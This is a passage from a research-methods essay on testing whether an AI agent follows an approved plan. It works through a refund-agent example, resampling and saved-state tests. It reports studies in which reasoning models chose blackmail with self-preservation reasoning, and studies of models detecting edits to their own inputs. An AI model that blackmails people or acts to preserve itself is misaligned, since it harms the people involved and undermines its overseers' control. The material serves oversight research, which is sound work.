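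The kind of edit matters more. In another experiment, Napa and colleagues told the models what kind of edit they had made and asked them to locate it. The models found an irrelevant extra step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one set of exam questions, but almost never found a paraphrased or deleted step. A changed fee is closer to a paraphrase than to an irrelevant step, although the agent can check the fee against the policy page.

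Some commercial models are better at detecting insertions, and newer ones may be better still. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models about everyday preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model always answered the same way. They then inserted an argument for the other option into the model's thinking, its reply or an earlier turn, and later asked whether the model had written everything itself. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing text that was its own. When the prompt gave it more help, it detected 95% of the insertions in its thinking.

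A model can also go back to its usual answer without detecting the edit. Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted preference in 48.6% of cases when the text was in its thinking, often while accepting the text as its own. Across models, detection accuracy was almost unrelated to how often the model went back (r = 0.08). Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style mainly affected detection, while a conflict with the model's preference mainly affected whether it went back. So even if a tester makes the 15% step look perfectly natural, the agent may still return to 10% because of its default behaviour.

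Traces left by the test software can also reveal an edit. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the software had added hidden tags to messages written by GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason to think the messages weren't its own. Comparing the raw input for the original and edited plans character by character would catch such a fault.

If an executor doesn't mention that its plan was changed, that is only weak evidence that it didn't notice. When Wang and colleagues had 14 models continue a conversation that contained a replaced turn, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement without being asked. The tester can ask the executor whether the plan looked altered, both in runs with the changed plan and in runs with the original. The tester should ask after the refund, because warning a model beforehand makes it more suspicious of unaltered text.

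### Letting the model write the replacement

Resampling avoids handwritten text. The tester removes a sentence and has the model itself write what comes next, many times over. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied the method to a model's reasoning as follows:

1. Take a finished piece of reasoning and choose a sentence, S.
2. Keep everything before S and delete the rest.
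3. Let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
4. Put S back, and let the model continue from there 100 times.
5. From the continuations in step 3, keep those that begin with a sentence different in meaning from S.
6. Compare the answers in these continuations with the answers from step 4.

Without step 5, many of the continuations would begin by restating S, and S would look unimportant only because the model kept writing it. To compare meanings, Bogdan and colleagues used software to turn each sentence into a list of numbers and measured how similar two lists were. They counted two sentences as different if their similarity was below the median for all pairs in the data.

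Let A be the answer when S is present, A′ the answer after resampling, and T the sentence that replaces S. The importance of S is:

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

D_KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a)/Q(a)), summed over all answers a

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

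This study used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had higher importance than sentences that did calculations. Under the older method, which forces an early answer, calculations had ranked highest. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that many calculations follow almost inevitably from an earlier decision, so the decision deserves more of the credit.

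One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its 13th sentence proposed converting the number to decimal first. In continuations that included this sentence, the model gave the correct answer, 19, much more often. Forcing the model to answer right after it misses the effect, because the model has chosen a better method but hasn't yet carried it out. Plan steps often affect the answer through the work that follows them.

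### An example with invented counts

Suppose the refund agent reasons before it acts, and one sentence of its reasoning is "I need to take off the 10% restocking fee." The tester resamples from that point and gets these results:

| Continuations | Runs | Refund $72 | Refund $80 | Divergence from first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept | 100 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Sentence resampled, all runs | 100 | 85 | 15 | 0.07 |
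| Next sentence differs in meaning | 40 | 28 | 12 | 0.32 |
| Fee never comes up again | 20 | 9 | 11 | 0.98 |

The importance by the formula above is the figure in the third row:

0.70 × ln(0.70/0.95) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.05) = −0.214 + 0.538 = 0.324

In 60 of the 100 resampled runs, the agent immediately wrote about the fee again, which is why the second row shows little change. In another 20, it brought up the fee later.

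Chance alone can make the estimated divergence positive, even when the two underlying distributions are identical. With two possible outcomes, and 40 runs on one side and 100 on the other, it would average about 0.02. The divergence becomes infinite if the resampled runs contain an amount that never occurs in the runs with the sentence kept, so the tester has to add a small count to every outcome. It also doesn't show which way the outcomes shifted, and it rises when one wrong amount replaces another, even if the share of correct refunds stays the same.

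Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a simpler measure, the change in the probability of the original answer:

advantage(S) = P(original answer | text up to and including S) − P(original answer | text before S)

In the example, this is 95% − 85% = 10 points. The result has a sign and is easy to read, but the second term includes runs where the model wrote S again. A sentence that the model always writes therefore has an advantage of zero, however much the model relies on it.

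### Content that comes back

The last row of the table corresponds to a stricter measure from Macar and colleagues, which they call counterfactual++ importance. It counts only runs in which the content of S never reappears:

importance++(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | no later sentence resembles S) ‖ p(A) ]

To find such runs, they delete S, resample, and find the sentence in the new text closest in meaning to S. If it is close enough to count as the same content, they resample again from that sentence, and repeat this until the content no longer reappears. The resilience of S is the number of times its content reappears.

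Macar and colleagues applied both measures to the blackmail scenario with four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. They started from 20 runs per model that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, fewer rounds than any other kind needed. Removing them entirely hardly changed the outcome (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove, and removing them changed the outcome more. The simpler importance measure had given all kinds of sentence roughly similar scores because the models often restored what the researchers had deleted.

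The finding about plan sentences is probably right in direction, but the measure may exaggerate it, because choosing runs by what the model writes later also selects for the outcome. An agent that deducts the fee will usually mention it, so the runs that never mention the fee will mostly end in $80 refunds, whatever effect the deleted sentence had. Similarly, a model that blackmails someone will nearly always write down a plan to do so first, so excluding runs with such a plan also excludes most of the runs with blackmail.

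Likewise, a tester who deletes step 3 from an approved plan may find that the agent recovers the fee from the policy page in some runs. Discarding those runs would change the question to what happens when the agent never thinks of the fee.

### Handwritten and resampled sentences

To compare the two kinds of edit directly, Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested an alternative. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in other runs. For the on-policy version, they resampled at the chosen point and kept sentences with the intended meaning.

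The first three kinds had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. The resampled sentences had much larger effects on it, and in some cases eliminated it completely. A second scenario, in which the model could expose the executive to others, gave similar results.

Sentences the same model had written in other runs did no better than the rest, so the difference can't be due to the model having written them. A more likely reason is that resampled sentences fit the surrounding text. For example, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" was an objection to what the model had just speculated, that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, whereas the handwritten "But wait, is this really the right approach?" could go almost anywhere. Macar and colleagues also gave an agent access to the model's word probabilities and had it choose insertions, but these still had less effect than resampled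 sentences.

The researchers also judged how each insertion affected the text right after it. The table shows the share of insertions with no visible effect on that text, and includes a similar experiment on mathematics problems.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
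| From another run of the same model | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In mathematics, the order was reversed, and the models ignored handwritten sentences least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a change of strategy does. Changing a fee in a plan is probably more like a mathematical correction, since "subtract 15%" means the same thing wherever it appears.

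The model's reaction to an edit was often brief. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed its immediate direction in 64.7% of cases, nearly as often as resampled ones (67.4%), but barely affected its final decision. A tester who recorded only the executor's next action could easily mistake such a brief change for lasting control by the plan.

### What counts as natural in an approved plan

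The blackmail results come from sentences inserted into a model's own reasoning, most of them vague doubts. An approved plan tells the executor what to do, and it arrives as an instruction, often from a person or another model. All of its text is therefore off-policy in the strict sense, but executors can still follow such text closely, as they did with the externally written priorities in *The Default Trap*.

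It matters little whether the executor would have written an edit, as long as the edited plan resembles plans that overseers would approve and the executor would receive in real use. "Subtract a 15% restocking fee" meets this standard if the shop sometimes changes its fee. "Add the 10% restocking fee" would probably appear in such plans only as a rare mistake. A step written in capital letters, or in a format that no other plan uses, does not meet the standard.

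Plans that overseers have changed count as natural, even if the planner would never have produced them. If overseers at the shop regularly delete the step of sending a closing email, that deletion is a realistic edit. The best source of edits may therefore be the record of changes overseers have already made.

A tester can check an edited plan by mixing it with real ones and asking overseers which they would approve. Approval alone is weak evidence that the edit looks natural, because people in the earlier user study readily trusted flawed plans, so the tester can also ask the overseers to pick out the altered plans. If they do no better than guessing, the edit is at least not obviously artificial to people. The executor may respond to cues that people miss, so it still makes sense to ask it after its runs whether any text seemed altered.

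The original objection fully applies when one model both plans and executes, and the plan stays in the log as the model's own earlier message. An edited plan is then a false record of what the model wrote, much like the earlier turns that Wang and colleagues fabricated. Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without disowning the fabricated text in 28% of cases. A refund agent that returned to its usual behavior without disowning the edited plan would look exactly like one that bypasses its plan.

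*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* includes a condition in which another model writes the next step of the reasoning and is told to begin with phrases such as "I need to" so that the step reads like the original. Matching the style may make the step less conspicuous, but the small effects of sentences from other models in the blackmail scenario suggest that the step also has to follow naturally from what came before.

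### Resampling from the planner

The tester can get natural plans by resampling the planner instead of the executor. For the fee step, the procedure would be:

1. Give the planner the same order, policy page and instructions that it had for the original plan.
2. Keep steps 1 and 2, and have the planner write the rest of the plan 100 times.
3. Remove plans that an overseer would reject.
4. Sort the remaining plans by what they tell the executor to do about the fee.
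5. Give each plan to the executor in a fresh run of the same task.
6. Compare the refunds between the groups.

Every plan starts from the same input, and chance in the planner's writing determines which group a plan falls into, so the order and the policy can't explain a difference in refunds. But the planner writes the later steps to fit step 3, so a plan that leaves out the fee there may also leave it out of the email. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the fee step and whatever the planner writes after it.

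Removing the rejected plans can undo some of this balance. If overseers approve a plan without a fee only when its other steps are unusually careful, the groups will differ in how careful their plans are as well as in the fee. The tester can run the rejected plans too and report the results with and without them.

Rules are better than similarity scores for sorting the plans. A measure of general meaning would probably treat "subtract a 10% fee" and "subtract a 20% fee" as the same sentence, although they lead to refunds that differ by $8. The median cut-off in the two studies of reasoning suits a broad question, such as whether the model is still making a plan, better than a question about one figure.

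Resampling the planner measures how much its ordinary variation affects the customer's refund, while editing the plan by hand measures what would happen if an overseer made a particular change. An overseer who wants to know whether deleting a step will prevent an action needs the hand edit, even if the planner would never omit that step.

### Steps that the planner always writes

Suppose 88 of the 100 plans say to subtract 10%, seven refer to the fee in the policy without giving a figure, and five omit the fee. Comparisons with the two smaller groups would be noisy. By the sample sizes given earlier, detecting a difference between 50% and 90% takes about 21 runs per group, so the tester would need around 420 plans to get 21 that omit the fee.

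None of the 100 plans contains a 20% fee. The true rate could be as high as about 3%, but it could also be zero, in which case resampling will never produce such a plan. This kind of test can't detect the effect of a step that never varies, however closely the executor follows it. Macar and colleagues faced the same limit when they studied how a model judges job applicants. They chose a model whose decisions varied and used only the eight prompts on which its answer changed from run to run, because the method "hinges on variability".

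One solution is to change what the planner sees. If the tester gives the planner a policy page with a 20% fee, the planner will write a normal plan that subtracts 20%, with a matching email. The executor then receives this plan together with the usual page, which still lists a 10% fee. The same mismatch could occur in a real shop that updated the page between planning and execution.

Macar and colleagues used a similar transplant to study hints. They asked a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and selected 40 pieces of reasoning that ended in the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then placed the first part of each under the same question without the hint and had the model continue it 100 times. The more of this reasoning the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.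 Transplanted text can therefore have a strong effect when it is a coherent passage about the same question, unlike the single sentences in the blackmail scenario. A complete plan written for the same order is more like the coherent passage than the single sentences.

### Cost and noise

Resampling takes a lot of compute. The responses that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At 100 continuations per sentence, resampling one response takes about 14,400 continuations. If each is half as long as the full response on average, the total is about 30 million tokens.

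A plan has far fewer points to resample, but every new plan needs an executor run, and running an agent can take much more compute than generating a paragraph of reasoning. Testing only the fee step on 40 orders, with 100 plans per order and one run per plan, takes 4,000 runs.

Doing fewer runs per case across more cases can help. For the job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence, then grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. A tester could likewise take a few plans for each of many orders and group them by how they handle the fee. This would estimate the average effect across orders, which is usually what the overseer wants, but it would give little information about any single order.

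The choice of measure also affects how many sampled runs are needed. *FOCUS* (2026) selects which parts of an agent's log to keep when the log grows too long. In 30 such decisions on office tasks, estimating each part's value through the divergence took about 100 times as many sampled runs as a simpler estimate. The simpler estimate was based on how often the agent's drafted next steps cited that part. The two methods selected mostly the same parts, but their rankings agreed only moderately. A tester with a definite prediction, such as a $64 refund, can compare how often it comes true instead of estimating the divergence.

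Hiding a sentence from the model and measuring the effect on later text takes even less computation. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticizes resampling for the amount of computation it requires and uses this method instead. Bogdan and colleagues tried a version of it too, but its results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average). They also point out that a model with part of its text hidden is processing unnatural input, which brings back the original problem.

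Du and colleagues studied reasoning that often ran to hundreds of steps, and found that testing each step separately flagged many that had no real effect. They instead looked for steps where the success rate shifted and stayed at its new level, and found few. In one response, a sentence that proposed rechecking the set-up of a problem changed nothing, while a similar sentence about the position of a single point raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the text were poor at picking out the steps that mattered, so a tester shouldn't rely on a model to choose which plan steps to resample.

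Very small samples are just as risky. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) counted a point in a model's reasoning as a possible breakthrough if at least three of four continuations from it solved the problem. A point with a true success rate of 50% would meet that threshold 31% of the time.

Limits on the length of a run can also make earlier text look more valuable than it is. Bulut cut reasoning at various points and allowed a fixed number of further tokens. Success often rose at later points only because the remaining work now fit within the limit. Bulut therefore compared each continuation with a fresh start that had the same total number of tokens. Only one of 178 combinations of problem and model passed all the checks for a real breakthrough. Similarly, a refund agent that resumes after step 3 has less left to do than one that starts at step 1, so a tester comparing them should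 allow the one that starts at step 1 enough extra actions to catch up.

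## Changing the plan during a run

Most of the tests so far change the plan before the executor starts. A tester can also let the refund agent read the order and the policy page under the original plan, then change the fee in step 3 and check how much the agent pays. Overseers change plans partway through real jobs, and an executor that follows a change made at the start may ignore the same change made later.

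Two designs suit agents that use tools. A saved-state test stops the run after some step, changes the rest of the plan and continues from there. A replay test gives the model the same recorded history with and without the plan, and compares its responses at each point.

### Continuing from a saved state

A saved-state test runs as follows:

1. Run the executor under the original plan and save its full state after each step.
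2. Restore the state after step k.
3. Change the steps that the executor hasn't carried out yet.
4. Let it continue several times under the changed plan.
5. Restore the same state and let it continue equally often under the original plan.

Both sets of runs share the same history, so luck before step k can't explain a difference between them. Restarting from the beginning doesn't rule this out. When Liu and colleagues reran bug repairs with their monitor, the actions before its first advice often had a similarity of only 0.8 to 0.9 with those in the original runs.

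The unedited continuations in the last step are still necessary. *RippleCP* (2026) compares matched branches of programming agents' runs. It can't control the models' randomness, so the difference between two branches sometimes changes sign. It repeats the unstable comparisons and keeps the contradictory results.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses saved states to find out why agents fail. In the system it studies, one agent plans and directs several others. A language model reads the log of a failed run, guesses which step went wrong, and rewrites the plan or an instruction at that step. The agents then continue from that step three times for each edit. These continuations succeeded in 17.6% of cases on two harder sets of tasks and 27.5% on an easier one. Both comparison methods worked from the end of the failed run, so we don't know how many failures would have been fixed by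 continuing from the same step without an edit.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether the agents had carried out each edit. Depending on the set of tasks, 29% to 67% of the edits were inconclusive, often because the agents hadn't carried them out. In one case, a web-browsing agent's new instruction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. A tester who looked only at the result could have concluded that the agent ignored its instructions. After Ma and colleagues added the missing tool and improved how the agent read PDFs, edits to the plan or instructions solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

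### What to save and restore

The agent's text and its environment must come from the same point in the run. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training programming agents, saves the file system and the matching context after every turn, and runs each branch in its own virtual machine. It also forbids background processes, so later turns don't depend on anything held only in the machine's memory.

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves the complete state, because the dialogue alone leaves out the changes tools have made. *Planarian* (2026) restores files, processes and remote services but leaves the agent's context as it is, so the context still includes the failed attempts. That helps an agent looking for a solution, but it would spoil a plan-edit test, because the context in the second branch would include what happened in the first.

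Some actions, such as a real refund, can't be undone. Rebuilding the state by repeating the recorded actions is also dangerous, since many actions take effect again each time. For the refund agent, repeating step 4 would pay the customer twice. *Belayer* (2026) avoids repeating actions for this reason.

A simulated shop avoids the problem. The tester can also stop the agent when it proposes a refund and read the amount before any money moves. *AgentCheck* (2026) instead stores every tool response from a clean run, returns the same responses in a second run with one altered, and reports where the two runs first diverge. But if a changed plan leads the agent to look up something new, there is no stored response to return.

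### A history written under the old plan

Once the refund agent has read the policy page, its log may contain a note such as "The 10% fee in the plan matches the policy." Changing step 3 leaves that note in place. If the agent then pays $72, it may be relying on its own notes rather than ignoring the plan.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of fallback in a web agent. Qwen2.5-7B chose each action from a list of those the web page allowed, and the researchers added random noise to the model's internal representation of that list. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element, so it could recover the choice from its history. The noise changed its decision only when the list was its sole source.

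Earlier reasoning can override the current situation. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid, described in text, to fetch a key and open a door. They copied the opening of its reasoning from one position, placed it after the description of another, and made the model choose an action immediately. The model gave a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the copied reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action it had originally chosen in the current position.

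The old plan can also remain in the application the agent is using. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) replayed web tasks to 60% of their recorded length and then inserted a message that changed the request. One agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user gave a new starting point. In the failed version, the agent left the old address in the route form and reported the times for the old route, even though it could acknowledge the message. A refund form already filled in with $72 could cause the same mistake.

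When the user corrected a request during the run, Claude Opus 4.5 met the new goal in just over half of the tasks within about 15 actions. Most of the six models almost never met the new goal without the correction, so these successes depended on it. Newer models probably handle such changes better.

To separate the influence of the history from that of the current plan, the tester can combine them in every way. With no figure on the policy page, the refund agent would produce these results:

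| Fee in the plan when the agent wrote its history | Fee in the plan now | Refund if the current plan decides | Refund if the history decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | $72 | $72 |
| 10% | 15% | $68 | $72 |
| 15% | 10% | $72 | $68 |
| 15% | 15% | $68 | $68 |

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes a related design in which an agent starts with turns copied from an earlier successful or failed run of the same task. The copied turns are either the first one or two, or all but the last one or two. The design uses only tasks with a success rate between 20% and 80%, which leaves room for the copied turns to help or harm.

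### After the first different action

Once two runs take different actions, they face different situations. Aghzal and colleagues removed the action that their agent had chosen from the list and let it continue with another. They then compared the new run with the original:

| Steps after the change | Same action in both runs | Overlap between the pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 22.2% | 0.63 |
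| 3 | 27.3% | 0.67 |

The overlap is the number of words that appear on both pages divided by the number that appear on either page. After a single step, the two runs were often on quite different pages, so the agent may have acted differently there only because it had different options.

The 28% figure probably overstates the effect of a typical plan edit. Removing the chosen action immediately forces the agent to do something else, while an agent given an edited plan can still take the same action as before. Aghzal and colleagues also don't report how often two untouched runs agree, and live websites can change between visits.

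The tester can still compare final results after the branches diverge. If the tester restores the same state for both plans and runs each one many times, a reliable difference in refunds comes from the edit. But the tester can't attribute a difference between the branches' fifth actions directly to the plan, because by then the two agents may have read different pages.

### Replacing one step of a failed run

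Testing every step in this way is expensive, because everything after the changed step has to run again. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, did this for failed runs on mathematics, programming, web search and medical browsing. For each step, a language model wrote three corrected versions with small changes. A step counted as responsible for the failure if at least one version led to success:

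responsibility(step) = 1 if any of the 3 replacements succeeds, otherwise 0

The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. This is weaker evidence about causes than it seems, because a run counts as repaired if just one of three continuations succeeds. If an unedited continuation would succeed 20% of the time and the replacements made no difference, at least one of three would still succeed in 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of cases. *DoVer* requires two successes in three, which would lower the figure to 10%.

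Many of the repaired runs were also never run to the end. For the two kinds of web task, a language model instead predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs of each kind by hand and estimated that 91% of the web-search repairs and 86% of the medical ones were correct. The model that wrote the corrections was also given the right answer, with instructions not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate on the web-search questions fell by 21 percentage points from 21.9%.

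### Replaying a history with and without the plan

In a replay test, the two versions never drift apart, because the recorded actions decide what happens next. Mehta and Datta used this method in *Plans Fade Fast* to measure how a plan affects a model's internal state over time. Llama-3.1-70B carried out 80 simulated household tasks in ALFWorld:

1. After the agent's first action, a message asked it for a step-by-step plan. The request and the reply stayed in its history.
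2. The agent continued with the task, and the researchers recorded the model's internal activity just before each action.
3. They gave the model the same actions and observations again without the request and the plan, recorded its activity at the same points, and discarded any action it proposed.

Let h_with and h_without be the lists of numbers that describe the activity in one layer of the model at the same point in the two versions. The contrast between them is:

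contrast = 1 − cos(h_with, h_without)

The contrast is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. Before the plan, it was below 10⁻⁸, which confirms that the replay reproduced the original history. Averaged over 15 layers, the contrast was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. It fell similarly in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.382 to 0.068.

In Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the contrast instead grew over the run, reaching about 0.13 at the latest points measured. This test was exploratory and used 15 tasks and longer runs, so it isn't a fair comparison between the models, but it shows that the rapid drop doesn't happen in every model.

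The contrast doesn't isolate the plan's content, because removing the exchange also changes the length and layout of the history. Mehta and Datta point out that the agent's later thoughts can repeat parts of the plan, and their replay copies those thoughts into the version that is supposed to have no plan. Deleting the reasoning from that version alone produced a contrast of about 0.02 in one layer even before the plan appeared, so any such deletion has to apply to both histories.

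### Why a falling contrast is not forgetting

The plan stayed in the model's input throughout one version and was never there in the other, so neither version can show what happens when a model forgets a plan or loses one it has already read.

A falling contrast means only that the two internal states became more alike. The version without the plan may have picked up the same information from the replayed thoughts, or the growing amount of shared text may have outweighed the plan. The latest observation may also have made the next action obvious without a plan, as when the agent has just put a potato in the microwave.

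Even a small difference in a model's internal state can determine its action. For example, the refund agent's state could be nearly the same under a 10% fee and a 15% fee until it has to write the amount.

Mehta and Datta tested the loss of text separately. Llama-3.1-70B attempted 30 household tasks five times under each of four rules for managing its history:

| What the agent kept | Successful runs |
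|---|---|
| Full history | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Basic instructions and the four latest messages | 33 of 150 (22.0%) |
| The same, plus the plan and the request for it | 31 of 150 (20.7%) |
| The same as the second row, plus automatic plan reminders | 37 of 150 (24.7%) |

Keeping the plan did not restore success. The shortened histories also lacked observations and earlier actions, such as which cupboards the agent had already searched, and a plan is much less useful to an agent that doesn't know how far it has got. The differences among the three shortened versions are small enough to be noise. The researchers kept only the totals, so they could not calculate confidence intervals that account for repeated runs of the same task.

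The test doesn't show that the plan was useless either, because no version removed only the plan and kept the full history. Regular plan reminders did raise success in the earlier bug-repair experiments.

### Changing one tool result or one sentence

Changing a tool result during a run is similar to changing a plan step, because the agent has to reconcile the new text with the rest of what it reads. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* took successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several sources, and replaced one important tool result in each with a false or useless one. The agent then continued with genuine tools. There were 3,175 such runs. Of those judged, 87.5% still ended with the right answer, and 54.8% did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71%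 to 78%.

Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence, but usually missed false evidence that read well. A 15% fee in a normal-looking plan step is false evidence that reads well, so it would not be surprising if the refund agent didn't mention it. A false result could also mislead an agent for several steps before the agent finds the truth with another search, so the final answer might not show the false result's effect.

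Okcu and colleagues measured the immediate effect of a single sentence. They stopped the grid agent's reasoning at various points and added a sentence stating that its second choice was the correct action. They then forced it to choose at once. The effect depended on how likely the model had been to choose the action that it eventually took in the original run:

| Probability of the eventual action before the edit | Choices that switched to the suggested action |
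|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases, so the model was responding to the content. Confidence also tends to grow as the reasoning goes on. When Okcu and colleagues adjusted for position in the reasoning, the correlation between confidence and switching weakened from −0.42 to −0.18 but remained significant.

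The same edit can therefore seem to have a strong or fairly weak effect depending on when the tester makes it. The log is a poor guide to when to make the edit. The model's preferred action typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. In the decisions where the model also stated its choice in writing, the preference had settled a median of 523 tokens before the statement. However, the forced choice gave the model no chance to reconsider, and models sometimes return to their original course after briefly changing direction.

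### Finding where an edit gets lost

If the refund agent still pays $72, it may have lost track of the new fee at any point between reading the plan and making the payment. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) divides this path into two parts, from the agent's reasoning to its stated decision and from the stated decision to the action, and measures each in simulated poker games.

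The agents almost always did what they had said they would do. When they had to write the decision on a labelled line, the action contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When software instead looked for the decision in ordinary text, the rates for the first two models rose to 26.4% and 22.0%. Most of that increase was measurement error, because the software sometimes misread the decision in sentences such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger".

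More errors occurred between the reasoning and the decision. Wang had Haiku write its estimated chance of winning, the share of the pot it would have to pay, the rule for choosing, and its decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below that share, raise if it was more than 0.05 above it, and call otherwise. In one hand, Haiku wrote 0.42 for its chance of winning and 0.167 for the share. The rule therefore required a raise, but Haiku called because the hand seemed weak.

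Haiku misapplied its own stated rule like this in 11.3% of decisions, nearly always towards caution, and DeepSeek did so in 3.1%. In a separate comparison, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate from 13.9% to 6.8%. These results show that a model can state a rule correctly and then not use it. They only check consistency, so they don't show that the written reasoning caused the decision.

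The refund agent could write the fee, the price and the refund on three labelled lines before it calls the refund tool. After a change to 15%, a $72 refund would then have a more specific explanation:

| Fee line | Refund line | Amount in the tool call | Where the change got lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $72 | $72 | Before or while the agent chose the fee |
| 15% | $72 | $72 | Between the fee and the calculated amount |
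| 15% | $68 | $72 | Between the stated amount and the payment |

As with any added instruction, every version needs the labelled lines, and the tester should repeat some runs without them.

### Changing the fee after the policy page

For the refund agent, the tester can combine these methods as follows:

1. Run the 40 orders under the original plan in a simulated shop and save the full state at each point in the table below.
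2. From each saved state, send the plan again with a 15% fee in one set of runs and with the original 10% fee in another, using the same covering message.
3. Record the first action that the two plans should make different.
4. Let the runs continue, and record the final refund, the email and any question to the overseer.
5. Repeat each continuation several times.

| When the plan changes | What the history already contains | First action that should differ |
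|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | Only the task and the original plan | The refund call |
| After the agent reads the order | The $80 price | The refund call |
| After it reads the policy page | The page's 10% fee | The refund call |
| After it writes "$72" in its notes | Its own calculation | The refund call |
| After it issues the refund | The payment | None, because the payment is final |

The tester needs to resend the original plan because a new message can change behaviour just by being recent. The tester could instead change the fee in the old plan without sending a message. The agent's notes might then quote a 10% fee from a plan that now has 15%, and the agent could reasonably assume it had misread the plan.

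The tester first scores the earliest action after the edit that the edit should affect. If the tester changes the fee before the agent reads the order, the agent's next action is to read the order under either plan, so that action can't show which plan the agent is following. The refund call is the first action that can, because it should reflect the new fee.

For the whole run, the tester can use the measure that Zou and colleagues applied to changed requests:

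success within k actions = (runs that meet the new goal within k actions of the change) / (all runs)

Plotting this share against k shows whether an agent adjusts at once or first follows the old plan and corrects itself later, which may be too late when the task involves refunds.

Suppose the agent pays $68 in 90% of runs when the fee changes before step 1, but in only 40% when it changes after the agent reads the policy page. The page is in the history by the time of payment in both cases, so its 10% figure alone can't explain the drop. When the fee changes later, the agent reads the page while the plan still agrees with it, and may settle on 10% then. To check, the tester can delete the agent's own notes about the fee from both sets of histories and continue the runs again. If the agent now pays $68 in well over 40% of the late-change runs, the notes were causing it to keep using the old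 fee.

Changing the plan after the agent has paid the refund is a useful check on the set-up. The payment can't change by then, so any difference in the recorded refund points to a fault, such as a second payment. The email may still change. If the agent has paid $72 and then tells the customer the refund was $68, it is following the new plan and ignoring what it has already done.

All continuations from one saved state share the same history, including any odd remark the agent wrote. The tester should therefore save states from several runs of each order and treat the continuations from each state as a group.

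## Necessary, sufficient and backup causes

If the refund agent still pays $72 with step 3 deleted, it didn't need the step. But the step may have determined the amount when it was there, because the agent may check the policy page only when the plan gives no fee. To find out whether the step is enough to produce the right refund, the tester has to add it in a case where the agent would otherwise get the refund wrong.

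Suppose the tester runs the $80 order many times, with and without step 3, and with and without the line on the policy page that gives the 10% fee. These invented figures are the share of runs that refund $72:

| | Policy line present | Policy line deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 present | 98% | 95% |
| Step 3 deleted | 96% | 4% |

With both the step and the policy line present, the agent deducts 10% in 98% of runs. Deleting the step lowers this rate by 2 points, and deleting the line lowers it by 3. Deleting both lowers it by 94, to 4%, and in those remaining runs the agent deducts 10% out of habit. Starting with neither source, adding only the step raises the rate by 91 points, and adding only the line raises it by 92. Neither source is therefore necessary when the other is present, and either one alone is nearly sufficient.

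A tester who tried only the two single deletions would see almost no effect. Even that small effect would be hard to confirm, because telling 98% from 96% takes about 1,140 runs per arm by the sample-size formula given earlier.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define three quantities for questions like this:

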